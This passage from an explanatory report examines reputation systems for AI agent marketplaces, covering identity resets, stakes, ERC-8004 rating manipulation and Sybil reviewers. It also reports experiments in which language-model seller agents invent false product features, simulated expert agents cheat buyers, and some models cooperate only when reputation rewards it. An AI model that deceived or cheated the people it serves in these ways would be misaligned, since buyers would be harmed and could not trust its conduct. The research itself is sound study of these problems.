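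If nobody can change names, a mild rule is enough to keep players honest: cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rule in the previous round. The rule fails once players can freely take new names, because a player can cheat, earn 2 instead of 1, and return as a newcomer whom everyone treats well. A much harsher rule, under which everyone cheats forever after a single act of cheating, would deter this in theory. But players sometimes cheat by accident, for example when a connection drops, and one accident would end all cooperation.

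A sturdier solution is to impose dues on newcomers, meaning that established players cheat them some of the time and the newcomers cooperate anyway. A player who cheats outside this arrangement gains 1 but must then start again as a newcomer, and a newcomer who is cheated gets −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. So the dues deter other cheating if established players impose them at least half the time. Turnover raises this threshold slightly, to about 58% if 10% of players leave each round.

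Dues are wasteful, because an established player and the newcomer they cheat earn 1 between them instead of 2. The average payoff per round falls from 1 to

1 − α/(2 − α).

This is a loss of about 5% if 10% of players leave each round, and 11% if 20% do. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour that every player has reason to stick to) does appreciably better in a large population whose members sometimes make mistakes. Nobody can tell an honest newcomer from a cheat with a new name, so players who welcome one also welcome the other. Established players must therefore do enough better than newcomers to make starting over unattractive, and taking from newcomers creates that gap with the least waste.

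In practice, dues rarely take the form of outright cheating. On eBay, new sellers may have to accept lower prices, and new buyers may have to wait for their checks to clear before a seller ships. Silverline might have to sell its first few orders at a discount. Friedman and Resnick consider limiting newcomers to small orders less efficient than a discount, because it prevents trades that would have helped both sides, while a discount passes money from the newcomer to the buyer. In their game, however, a cheat can't take more than a fixed amount. Small orders make more sense when a dishonest newcomer could run off with a large prepayment.

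The dues could burden AI agents more than people, because the loss grows with α and operators can launch new agents very quickly. Configuration binding would make this worse, because an agent would owe dues again after every update.

An entry fee for each new name is a more direct way to make a fresh start expensive. It can work without anyone having to judge misconduct, but a fee high enough to deter a large company's agent from cheating may be more than an honest one-person business can afford.

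Friedman and Resnick prefer identifiers that each person can get only once in each market. An intermediary checks who the person is and signs a new identifier for them, using encryption so that it never learns which identifier it has signed. Participants stay anonymous but can't get a second trusted identifier, which restores almost full cooperation in the model. For AI agents, the intermediary would have to issue one identifier to each operator. It would also have to check who owns each company, because an operator could otherwise set up ten shell companies and get an identifier for each.

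### When theft pays more than honesty

A trusted seller handles more money than an unknown one, so it can also steal more. *Tempting the Agent* builds this into a model in which reputation has two parts, each running from 0 to 1. The level, F, measures how good an agent's ratings are, and the maturity, M, measures how much evidence supports them. Together they determine demand, v(F, M), the amount of business customers entrust to the agent. The paper's simulations use v = √(F × M), so an agent with perfect ratings but a maturity of 0.25 gets half as much business as one that scores 1 on both.

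In each period the agent either works honestly or makes a one-time grab for the money in its care and starts over. The two choices are worth:

honest work = f·v − cost of quality − cost of tying up the stake + β × value of carrying on

theft = (θ − s)·v − r + β × value of starting over

Here f is the agent's fee per dollar of business, θ is the share of each dollar it could steal, and s is the stake it would forfeit per dollar. The reset cost, r, is the direct expense of getting back into business. The discount factor, β, is today's value of a dollar earned next period.

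Suppose Brightline earns a profit of $2,000 a month and has a monthly discount factor of 0.95. Permanent exclusion would cost it 2,000/(1 − 0.95), or $40,000. But if it can return under a new name and recover its old business after five months without profit, it loses only 2,000 + 1,900 + 1,805 + 1,715 + 1,629, or about $9,000. It would therefore gain from any theft worth more than that. If it would also forfeit a $10,000 stake held by the marketplace, the threshold rises to about $19,000.

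| Time needed to rebuild | Smallest tempting theft | With a $10,000 stake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $2,000 | $12,000 |
| 5 months | $9,000 | $19,000 |
| 12 months | $18,400 | $28,400 |
| 24 months | $28,300 | $38,300 |
| Never | $40,000 | $50,000 |

The middle column also shows what an honest newcomer gives up while it builds a reputation. A marketplace could raise the threshold to $18,400 by making every newcomer wait 12 months instead of five, but this would cost each honest newcomer another $9,400. A stake raises the threshold slightly more and costs an honest newcomer less. If Brightline could otherwise earn 1% a month on its $10,000, the stake costs it $100 a month, or $2,000 in present value even if it trades forever. But Brightline needs the $10,000 up front, and someone has to judge whether it has forfeited the money.

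A fixed stake also deters theft less as a seller grows. If Brightline holds $50,000 in prepaid orders, a $10,000 deposit will not stop its operator from disappearing with the money. *Tempting the Agent* therefore makes the stake proportional to the business an agent handles. Another option is escrow, in which a third party holds the buyer's payment until the work passes inspection. This reduces θ, the share that the seller can steal.

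### How reputation can increase temptation

One might expect a better reputation always to make an agent more honest, since it has more to lose. *Tempting the Agent* shows that the opposite can happen. When reputations change very slowly and there is no stake, the temptation to steal rises with reputation if

θ > f/(1 − β).

The right-hand side is the value of present and future fees from a dollar of business that continues every period. In the paper's main example, the agent earns 6 cents in fees per dollar and could steal 70 cents. With a discount factor of 0.95, the fees are worth $1.20, so extra business gives the agent more reason to stay honest. With a discount factor of 0.9, they are worth only 60 cents, so extra business increases the gain from theft more than the gain from honesty. An operator that plans to close down soon resembles the second case, however good its ratings are.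 When reputations change faster, a better reputation can increase the temptation to steal at some reputation levels and reduce it at others.

The model's results also suggest that letting a thief keep its name can be worse than making it start over. If a theft counts as just one more bad rating, a well-established agent keeps most of its record and customers. In the simulations, stealing was generally profitable in fewer situations when a thief had to restart from almost nothing. A marketplace should therefore cut a thief's reputation sharply. But if the old name becomes worth less than a new one, the thief will switch, so how the marketplace treats newcomers limits how much any loss of reputation can hurt.

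Stakes help, but they have drawbacks beyond the return that honest agents lose on their capital. The paper proves that a larger stake never increases the effort that always-honest agents put into quality, and may reduce it. Good work pays off by attracting more business, and business is less profitable if each extra dollar of it requires a larger deposit. If tying up money is expensive enough, a larger stake can even make agents that handle a lot of business more tempted to steal, because it makes honest work less attractive too. Under the model's assumptions, this never turns an honest agent into a thief, at least when reputations barely change. The paper suggests paying interest on stakes or accepting assets with few other uses, and setting the stake no higher than deterrence requires.

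### ERC-8004's open ratings

Fake ratings are usually hard to study because marketplaces keep their data private, but anyone can read the records in the ERC-8004 registries. The registries went live on Ethereum on January 29, 2026, and *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that they had more than 550,000 registered agents by October.

The identity registry gives each agent a token that points to a file with its name, description and services. The owner can transfer this token, so an operator could also buy a good record instead of earning or faking one. In the reputation registry, any wallet can rate an agent except those of its owner and authorised operators. A rating consists of a number, two optional tags that say what it measures, and an optional link to evidence such as a proof of payment. Reviewers can revoke ratings and others can reply to them, but the original entries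 stay. The standard also describes a validation registry for independent checks of an agent's work.

ERC-8004 deliberately leaves scoring to others. Its built-in function for averaging ratings requires the buyer to specify which reviewers to count, and the standard warns that counting everyone invites Sybil attacks. It relies on separate services to work out which reviewers deserve trust.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains, from the registries' launch on each chain until May 13, 2026. The registries opened on BNB Smart Chain and Base around February 3. The validation registry was not yet running on any of the three chains.

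| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
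| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once these are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most of the registered agents are placeholders. Of these, 49,187 share the same stock description of a trading agent, almost all of them on BNB Smart Chain. The ratings are also concentrated among a few reviewers, especially on that chain, where 76 reviewers posted an average of 387 ratings each.

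### Four conditions for a trustworthy score

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that an average rating must meet before buyers can trust it. The ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale, a few dishonest reviewers must not be able to move the average at will, each rating must reflect a real transaction, and manipulation must cost more than it brings in. They conclude that ERC-8004 meets none of them.

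The ratings have no common scale because reviewers can enter almost any number under any tag. Some rate from 0 to 5, some rate from 0 to 100, and some enter an agent's revenue in dollars. Of the 764 values above 100 on Base, 730 are revenue figures. If a buyer averaged a rating of 90 with a revenue of $1,600, the agent would score 845. Looking at one tag at a time doesn't fully solve this, since reviewers on Ethereum use both 0 to 5 and 0 to 100 under the tag "review".

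The lack of limits also means that one reviewer can set an agent's average to any realistic value. If an agent has n ratings with a mean of m, a single new rating moves the mean to a target τ if its value is

(n + 1)τ − nm.

Suppose Brightline has nine ratings with a mean of 80 and its operator wants 95. One rating of 230 (10 × 95 − 9 × 80) is enough. The same formula works for sabotage. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its mean to zero.

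Capping ratings at a maximum value, such as 100, prevents this trick but not the use of many fake ratings. To raise the mean to τ, a cheat then needs

k = n(τ − m)/(maximum − τ)

top ratings, rounded up. Brightline's operator would need nine to reach 90 and 27 to reach 95. Most agents on ERC-8004 have so few ratings that far fewer will do. Among ratings that appear to use a 0 to 100 scale, the median agent on each chain needs just one more top rating to reach 90, and 68% to 88% of agents need five or fewer.

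These calculations apply to a buyer who counts every reviewer, which the standard advises against. A buyer with a good list of reviewers would be much safer. But Xiong and colleagues found no established system for compiling such a list, and an agent that has never dealt with any of the reviewers can't easily compile its own.

Almost no ratings come with evidence of a real transaction. Proof of payment is optional, and reviewers supplied it for at most 0.6% of ratings on any chain. Xiong and colleagues checked whether reviewers had paid without reporting it by looking for payments in the form used by x402, a protocol that lets software pay for online services. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had made such a payment during the study period, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings. The other reviewers may have used free services, paid in another way or paid from another wallet, so their ratings are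 not necessarily fake, but a buyer has no way to check them.

A single rating, costing $0.0027, is enough to move the median agent on Base above 90. Among agents whose payments the researchers could trace, the median agent had received $0.70, about 259 times as much. Manipulation is therefore cheap, but not necessarily profitable. A better score brings in only some extra sales, and there is little to gain in a market where the typical paid agent has earned less than a dollar, though the incentive will grow if the market does.

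### How reliable the Sybil figures are

A new wallet needs some currency before it can pay transaction fees. Xiong and colleagues trace who first funded each reviewer's wallet, who first funded that sender, and so on, and flag reviewers whose money came from the same source. This is a sensible clue, because someone who runs 50 wallets may well fund them all from one account. But it can also implicate strangers, such as two clinics that buy their first currency at the same exchange, because the exchange may fund both wallets from the same account. Xiong and colleagues exclude smart contracts (programs on the blockchain) from the list of suspicious funders, but exchanges often pay out from ordinary accounts. The study reports no error rate for the test.

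The few ratings that come with a proof of payment give some reason for caution. On Base, the test flags 92.6% of them, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues take this as a sign that the proofs are worthless, since reviewers can enter anything they like. But they also report that 669 of the 770 proofs contain codes that lead to actual payments, nearly all into one escrow account, so at least 612 ratings that cite a real payment came from flagged reviewers. These reviewers may have bought from their own agents, cited other people's payments, or been genuine customers of a platform that set up their wallets. The data can't settle this because the escrow account hides which agent each payment was for.

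The flagged ratings don't all look like paid praise either. Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, they raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum, lowered it by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain, and made almost no difference on Base. On Base they also covered 98.5% of the rated agents that had no registration file, and it is hard to see who would gain from promoting those. Some of the activity may be automated risk scoring, since "contractrisk" and "counterparty" are among the common tags on Base. Such ratings would still mislead a buyer who took them for the opinions of independent customers.

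A case on Base gives much stronger evidence of coordination. One operator funded 80 wallets through a single smart contract. Each wallet gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction. The basic test would have excluded these wallets because a contract had funded them, so it can miss Sybils as well as flag honest reviewers. The shares in the table could therefore be too high or too low. The lack of proof of payment is a firmer finding, and it alone makes the raw averages a poor basis for choosing a seller.

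### Medians, payments and limits on trust

Three remedies tackle different parts of the problem.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What a cheat can still do | Cost to honest agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median instead of mean | One extreme rating decides the score | Outnumber honest reviewers | Very little |
| Ratings tied to payments | Nearly free fake ratings | Buy from itself | Users of free services may have no say |
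| Limits on trust passed to unknown accounts | Losses that grow with the number of fake accounts | Earn trust, then steal up to the limit | Some legitimate payments fail |

The median is the middle rating when all the ratings are sorted. If Brightline has nine ratings of 80, adding one absurd rating leaves its median at 80. But ten fake ratings of 100 would outnumber the real ones and raise the median to 100, for less than 3 cents on Base. The mean, with each rating capped at 100, would rise only to 90.5. The median is better against a few extreme ratings but can be worse once most ratings are fake, which is easy to achieve when most agents have only a handful of real ratings.

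Counting each reviewer only once would help a little, since one reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times, but it wouldn't stop an operator with many wallets. Xiong and colleagues therefore suggest limiting the influence of each funder, or of each group of wallets with a common funder. Such a limit has the same weakness as their test, because honest reviewers who use the same exchange would share one low limit.

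Tying ratings to payments makes fake ratings more expensive. The registry would accept a rating, or give it full weight, only after checking that the reviewer had paid the agent. Brightline's operator could still buy gloves from itself and get the money back, minus the marketplace's fee. With a 5% fee, ten fake orders of $100 each would cost $50 instead of 3 cents. If the registry weighted ratings by the money spent, matching the influence of $10,000 in real sales would cost $500. A seller about to collect large prepayments may still find that worth paying. Xiong and colleagues recommend both payment checks and weighting by payment volume, but they have not tested either.

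AgentValve, a protocol by Zhang and colleagues, limits how much money buyers can lose to unknown accounts instead of trying to work out which ratings are real. Each agent sets a monetary limit on its trust in another agent, and trust can pass along a chain. If the clinic trusts a second clinic up to $300, and the second clinic trusts Brightline up to $200, the first clinic can pay Brightline up to $200 even though they have never dealt with each other. Other chains between them can raise this limit.

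When the clinic pays Brightline $150, the protocol sets aside $150 of trust on every link in the chain so no one else can use it at the same time. If the clinic is satisfied, the trust becomes available again and the clinic gains a direct link to Brightline worth $150. If the clinic reports a bad outcome, every link permanently loses the $150 of trust. If the clinic reports nothing before a deadline, the links go back to what they were.

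Fake accounts gain nothing under this system by praising one another. Brightline's operator could create 10,000 accounts that trust each other without limit, but money from honest buyers would still have to pass through a link from an honest agent to one of the operator's accounts. If all such links add up to $200, honest buyers can have at most $200 at risk with the whole group at any moment. In tests with up to 10,000 fake accounts, adding accounts did not change the amount at risk. Under two simpler systems, which set spending limits by the number or total value of good reviews, the amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of fake accounts.

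Newcomers still need a first link from one of a set of trusted accounts, and a seller has to buy it with a nonrefundable fee equal to the trust it receives. Silverline would have to pay $100 before it could take its first $100 order, though it could then earn more trust from satisfied buyers. Someone also has to choose the trusted accounts, and the protocol relies on those accounts being honest.

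The main practical problem is that strangers may have no chain of trust between them. Zhang and colleagues built a test network of 1,055 accounts from Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments of up to about $12. For 44 of them, no combination of chains could carry the full amount. Only 13 payments went through when each could use one chain of at most two links, and 50 went through when each could use up to eight chains of up to ten links. In a denser artificial network of 8,192 accounts, all 100 went through under the looser limits. The protocol would therefore work worst in a young market, where few agents know one another.

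Dishonest buyers can also destroy trust between honest agents by reporting good service as bad. The protocol limits this damage to a multiple of what they have paid honest sellers. If chains can have six links, each dollar paid can destroy up to $5 of trust. Buyers can also tie up trust by paying and then staying silent until the deadline.

AgentValve limits losses at any one moment but not over time. Brightline could deliver honestly for a year, build up $50,000 of trust and then take the money. If buyers discover a fraud only after the deadline, the seller keeps its trust and can repeat the fraud. A marketplace could reduce the risk of a seller building up trust and then disappearing by capping the total trust each operator can hold. With a five-month rebuilding period and a $10,000 stake, a cap just under $19,000 would leave Brightline's operator with nothing to gain from disappearing.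 The marketplace could raise the cap if the operator deposited more.

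## How language-model agents respond to reputations

Caps and deposits limit what an operator can gain by cheating, but how the agents themselves respond to reputations is a separate question. Experiments can test whether an agent behaves better when its own reputation is at stake, which matters for deterrence, and whether it uses others' reputations when deciding how to deal with them, which matters for selection. An agent could do only one of these.

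*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tests separately whether agents care about their own reputations and whether they use the reputations of others. Both tests use the prisoner's dilemma, a game like Friedman and Resnick's, in which each player gains by defecting but mutual cooperation beats mutual defection. Every game lasts one round, so players cannot reciprocate later. In the first test, the researchers tell an agent either that its choice will go on its public record or that the choice is anonymous. In the second, they show the agent an opponent with a high, medium or low reputation score. Most other experiments change several things at once, which makes the two effects harder to separate.

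### Gossip and the value of a good name

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the clearest evidence that agents protect their own reputations. It introduces ALIGN, a system in which agents gossip about one another, and tests it with eight models. In the main game, nine agents take turns as donor and recipient. A donor can give up 1 unit to give the recipient 5, the same ratio as in the certificate checks described earlier. No pair meets twice, so a donor can gain from giving only if other agents hear about it. After each decision, the recipient posts a message about the donor in a permanent public log, using one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism. In the comparison runs, agents post no messages.

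Suppose that helping keeps an agent in good standing and that refusing ends all help from others. With a cost c, a benefit b and a discount factor γ, an agent that starts as a donor and always helps earns

−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²).

This is positive if γ is greater than c/b, which is 0.2 here. Zhu and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a donor gains much more from a good reputation than it gives up by helping. But if everyone knows which round is the last, the final donor has nothing to gain from helping. The donor before that then has no reason to protect its reputation either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

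The table shows how often donors helped. Zhu and colleagues class the first four models as reasoning models, and the rest are chat models.

| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, last round known |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 0% |
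| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |

The reasoning models helped only when a good reputation could benefit them. When Zhu and colleagues lowered the discount factor to 0.5, o4-mini still helped 97% of the time, but at 0.1, below the threshold, it helped 1% of the time. GPT-4o mini almost always helped at all three discount factors. Gossip made it help more, but its choices apparently did not depend on the value of its reputation.

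The prompts made the connection easy to see. They included instructions to be self-interested and far-sighted, and a warning to donors that the recipient's message would be permanent and might affect how others treated the donor. Even so, the results were uneven. Qwen3-235B's 69% has a standard error of 24 percentage points, and in a variant where both players choose at the same time, Llama 4 Maverick cooperated only 17% of the time with gossip.

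RepuNet, the reputation system that Hu and colleagues accept as a success under favourable conditions, also greatly increased cooperation. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested it on groups of 20 agents running GPT-4o mini, telling some agents to care about the group and others to care about themselves. After each encounter, an agent writes assessments of its partner and its own standing, each with a score from −1 to 1. It then decides whether to keep the partner as a contact and whether to gossip about it.

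The agents faced three situations. The first was a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the second, they chose whether to join an energy-saving scheme that was inconvenient for them but good for the group. In the third, one agent invested money with another, which could then keep or break its promise about how to divide the proceeds. Ren and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which mattered. The table gives average cooperation over the last five rounds of five runs.

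| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy scheme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Most of the rise in cooperation came from assessments based on direct dealings. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators finding one another and cutting off defectors could explain part of the rise. That explanation works less well for the energy scheme, where each agent decides for itself whether to join, regardless of its contacts, so many agents there must have changed their own conduct. But RepuNet also makes agents reflect after every encounter on how they are doing, and this alone might make them more cooperative. Ren and colleagues had no comparison group that reflected equally often on something else.

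### A penalty, a reminder and a placebo

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, included such a group in a simulated marketplace. Thirty seller agents each revised a product listing over six rounds. Buyers preferred listings with more attractive features, so a seller could gain by inventing features, for example by claiming that its gloves were clinically tested. The researchers knew which claims were true, but the marketplace received only complaints, including mistaken ones from satisfied buyers. They ran the experiment with four models: Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

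Their penalty rule, CARP, lowers a seller's reputation each round by

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

CARP penalizes a seller only when complaints come from more than about 7.5% of its buyers. At 17.5%, the penalty is 0.1c for a seller with no reputation and 0.46c for one with a perfect reputation, where c sets the overall severity. The penalty rises with reputation because the researchers assume that buyers check top sellers' claims less carefully, so fewer of their lies lead to complaints. Honest sellers kept all their sales under CARP, compared with 96% under a Beta score and 91% under a flat penalty with no tolerance for mistaken complaints.

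The penalty came with SPARC, a short note that software adds to a seller's prompt after the seller's reputation falls. The note says that the seller's score and sales fell after it changed its listing and tells it to reverse that change, without mentioning honesty. In one version the note disappears after the round, while in the other a reminder of the lesson stays until the end of the run.

To find out what caused any improvement, Yang and colleagues also wrote a placebo, a note that resembles the real one but lacks its supposedly active ingredient. It was about as long as the SPARC note and appeared in the same rounds, but only asked the seller to review how it organised and worded its listings. They then compared four groups:

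| Group | Penalty for false claims | Note | False claims, with lasting notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | None | Starting point for comparison |
| B | No | Placebo | Almost the same as A |
| C | Yes | Placebo | Almost the same as B |
| D | Yes | SPARC | 17 to 62 percentage points below B |

Sellers in groups A and B behaved similarly, so extra text or a well-timed pause to reflect does not make sellers honest. The similarity between B and C is more surprising, because sellers in group C saw their star ratings and sales and knew that sales depended on reputation. Losing both still barely changed their behaviour. Sellers improved greatly only when they read in the SPARC note that their last change was to blame.

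Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interest, because the sellers restrained themselves only when false claims cost them sales. But the placebo can't rule out simple obedience, since the SPARC note contains an instruction that the placebo lacks. A direct test would give the same note to sellers that had lost nothing. The researchers report a similar test in which a version of the note appeared every round, and sellers became honest even when lying carried no penalty. The wording therefore seems to explain much of the effect, while the penalty determines when a seller sees it. A prompt can make agents act on a sanction, but the result doesn't settle whether they can feel one, which Hu and colleagues deny.

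Stating the rule was much less effective. In another set of runs, the prompt explained every round that unsupported claims lead to complaints, a lower reputation and fewer buyers. Sellers often repeated this reasoning, but about half of the claims they added were still false, compared with 6% to 31% with SPARC. In a separate test with a strong instruction to beat competitors, a warning reduced false claims to 48% for GPT-4.1 mini and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Gemma and Llama remained at 81% and 72%.

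ALIGN's prompt also warned about reputation, and most models in that study cooperated. This may be because donors had only two choices and every payoff was stated, whereas a seller has to work out which of its claims drove buyers away while its rivals' listings tempt it to make more.

In a real marketplace, an honest operator could add a reminder like SPARC's, preferably the lasting version, because sellers without the lasting version went back to making false claims once their scores recovered. An operator that profits from false claims would leave the reminder out. Even when the penalty doesn't deter such a seller, it still protects buyers by reducing the seller's sales.

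### When buyers ignore a bad record

Selection depends on buyers using the records they have. The CARP simulations used a formula that made demand rise with reputation, so they don't show whether buyer agents would favor sellers with better reputations on their own. When the researchers showed language-model buyers an honest listing and one padded with false features, the buyers chose the padded one at least 80% of the time.

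The agents in ALIGN used what they heard. They couldn't choose their partners, but they could refuse to help. When Zhu and colleagues added a greedy agent that never helped and never posted anything, the others helped it less as reports of its behaviour accumulated. Reasoning models criticised about three-quarters of refusals, while chat models usually described them neutrally.

The researchers also tried two colluding agents that never helped, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most models, ordinary agents still earned more than the colluders, because they checked the gossip against their own experience. That defence would be weaker for a buyer with no experience of the seller or its critics. The log's messages also contained more information than a simple rating. When Zhu and colleagues replaced them with ones and zeros without explaining which was good,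 cooperation fell sharply. Even with an explanation, several models cooperated less than with full messages.

In RepuNet, agents could cut ties with one another. In snapshots of the networks, well-regarded agents formed dense clusters and isolated those with low reputations. But about 90% of the gossip in the energy scheme was positive, so agents rarely warned one another. This may help explain why removing gossip made so little difference.

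Buyers did much worse in the simulated market for expert services in Erlei and Meub's *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026). Each market had four experts and four buyers, all running GPT-5.1, and lasted 16 rounds. Each buyer has a small or a big problem, but only the expert knows which. A basic treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only small problems, while a major treatment costs 6 and solves both. The expert can cheat by giving the basic treatment for a big problem (under-treatment), giving the major treatment for a small one (over-treatment), or charging for the major treatment after giving the basic one (overcharging).

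In half the markets, experts kept the same names, so buyers could remember how each had treated them. In the other half, the software shuffled the names every round. Buyers never saw one another's experiences. The researchers also varied the experts' instructions. The table shows the study's regression estimates of how recognisable names changed the share of decisions in which experts intended to cheat, in markets without other safeguards. These differences varied over the 16 rounds.

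| Experts' instructions | Under-treatment | Over-treatment | Overcharging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise own payoff | No clear change | Not estimated | 2 points lower |
| No stated goal | 6 points lower | Not estimated | 2 points lower |
| Care only about fairness | No clear change | 22 points higher | No clear change |
| Maximise joint payoff | 7 points lower | 11 points higher | 12 points lower |

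Over-treatment is a kind of cheating that is hard to catch through private reputation, because a buyer whose problem is solved can't tell whether the basic treatment would have been enough, and so has no reason to think worse of the expert. This explains why reputation fails to prevent over-treatment, but not why over-treatment became more common.

The buyers' behaviour explains much of the remaining fraud. They chose mainly on price and kept returning to cheap experts who had cheated them. With self-interested experts, the buyers in a market earned $55 in total when names were stable and $160 when names were shuffled. They could have earned about $102 by staying out of the market. When the experts had no stated goal, however, stable names raised buyers' earnings from $103 to $184.

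The simulation copies Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter's 2011 experiment with people, in which making sellers recognisable lowered under-treatment from 73% to 64% and overcharging from 79% to 62%. Among GPT-5.1 experts with no stated goal, under-treatment fell from nearly 100% to 87%. Overcharging rose from 62% to 100% in this comparison, although the regressions showed a slight fall in how often experts intended to overcharge.

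Reputation may have done so little partly because everyone knew that the market would close after 16 rounds, and not only because buyers were passive. Standard theory predicts that self-interested experts who know the end point will ignore a private reputation from the start. ALIGN's reasoning models also stopped cooperating when they knew which round was the last. A market with a shared record of complaints and no fixed end would test reputation more fairly.

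### Individual records and group labels

An agent may also judge a seller by the group it belongs to. The clinic's agent might favour a seller from its own trade association, even one that has treated it badly. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tested such conflicts between group membership and past treatment with 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models. Each agent belonged to one of two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. After ten rounds of sharing points, it divided another ten points among a member of its own group, a member of the other group and itself.

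The group name alone had a modest effect, typically leading agents to give their own group's candidate about two more points when giving points away left them with fewer. A history of members favouring one another added about 3.5 to 8 points for 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. To test whether an individual's record could outweigh this, Chen wrote a history in which each group favoured itself except for two individuals. The candidate from the agent's own group had always given the agent 0 to 2 points out of 10, and the other group's candidate had always given it 8 to 10.

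Eleven of the 15 OpenAI models then gave more to the generous outsider. The difference ranged from 1.3 points for GPT-4o to 8.9 for GPT-5.6 Terra. The four smallest models still favoured their own group, GPT-4.1 mini by 4.3 points. These tests hid the group names while the models chose. When Chen showed the names, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 went back to slightly favouring their own group. A marketplace that shows a seller's affiliation next to its rating might weaken the rating's influence on some buyers.

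The record in this test showed how each candidate had treated the agent itself, so the test is closer to direct reciprocity than to reputation. In another of Chen's tests, which is closer to an ordinary bad review, agents learned that a member of their group who had not been involved in their earlier dealings had been caught cheating. Agents on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models then gave the cheat nothing. Their treatment of the group's other members changed by less than a point on 14 models.

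In tests of 11 models, established members of a group received about nine points, while newcomers, who had no record, received about one. Honest newcomers may therefore face something like Friedman and Resnick's dues even if no marketplace imposes them. The numbers depend on the wording of the prompt, which changed the effect of group history by about two points in the stronger models and nearly eliminated it in some weaker ones.

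### Stable names, short runs and assigned goals

Agents in all these experiments could keep track of others more easily than they could in an open market. Even where buyers couldn't recognise experts from one round to the next, no operator swapped a model or opened a new account to escape a bad record. Recognition mattered a great deal in Chen's results, where favouritism based on candidates' history fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models when the candidates appeared under new names with their group labels hidden. Whitewashing would break the link between a seller and its record in the same way.

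Most of the runs were also short. ALIGN's main game lasted 36 rounds, but only one pair played in each, so every agent made four decisions about whether to help. The sellers in the CARP study had six rounds to learn. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026) describes a longer test, in which five agents with lasting memories played 50 games of Avalon, a game of hidden roles and deception. The agents described Charlie as "subtle" 38 times, which the paper presents as a sign of a consistent reputation. But they also used the word 35 times for Diana, so the descriptions didn't distinguish the players very well.

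The goals in the prompts sometimes mattered far more than reputation. In the expert market without other safeguards, self-interested experts under-treated buyers in essentially every case, with or without recognisable names. Experts whose prompt told them to care only about fairness under-treated buyers less than 5% of the time. Operators write these prompts, so the experiments show little about how an agent would respond to its ratings if its operator also adjusted its goals to increase profits.

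Reputation may also be less effective at promoting cooperation than arrangements that bind agents in advance. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games where selfish choices hurt the group. Without any added mechanism, all six consistently defected. Playing repeatedly with the same partner encouraged cooperation, but this effect weakened drastically when partners changed, even though agents could see their new partners' past choices. The most effective mechanisms were contracts, which set payments between players based on their actions, and mediators, which choose for players that delegate to them.

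## Which penalties restrain AI agents

Unlike contracts and mediators, which work before anyone has cheated, a penalty comes afterwards, and someone has to impose it and bear the cost. If Brightline sends the clinic 1,900 pairs of gloves instead of 2,000, the clinic's agent could spend its own money to hurt Brightline, complain to the marketplace's court, call for Brightline's expulsion, or demand the missing 100 pairs.

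| Penalty | Who imposes it | Who bears the cost of enforcement | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer punishment | Any other agent | The agent that punishes | Destroys some of the violator's money |
| Court fine | An adjudicator, after a complaint | The marketplace, and the complainant if there is a filing fee | Takes money from the violator and may pass some to the victim |
| Expulsion | The marketplace or a vote | Everyone who loses a trading partner | Prevents further violations under that identity |
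| Restitution | The marketplace, a court or a vote | Whoever has to recover the goods | Undoes some or all of the harm |

### Costly punishment in public goods games

Economists often study peer punishment with a public goods game. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) ran a version with language models, in which four players each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so the contributor loses 0.6 on it while the group gains 0.6. If all four contribute everything, each ends the round with 32 tokens, but a player who contributes nothing while the others contribute everything ends with 44.

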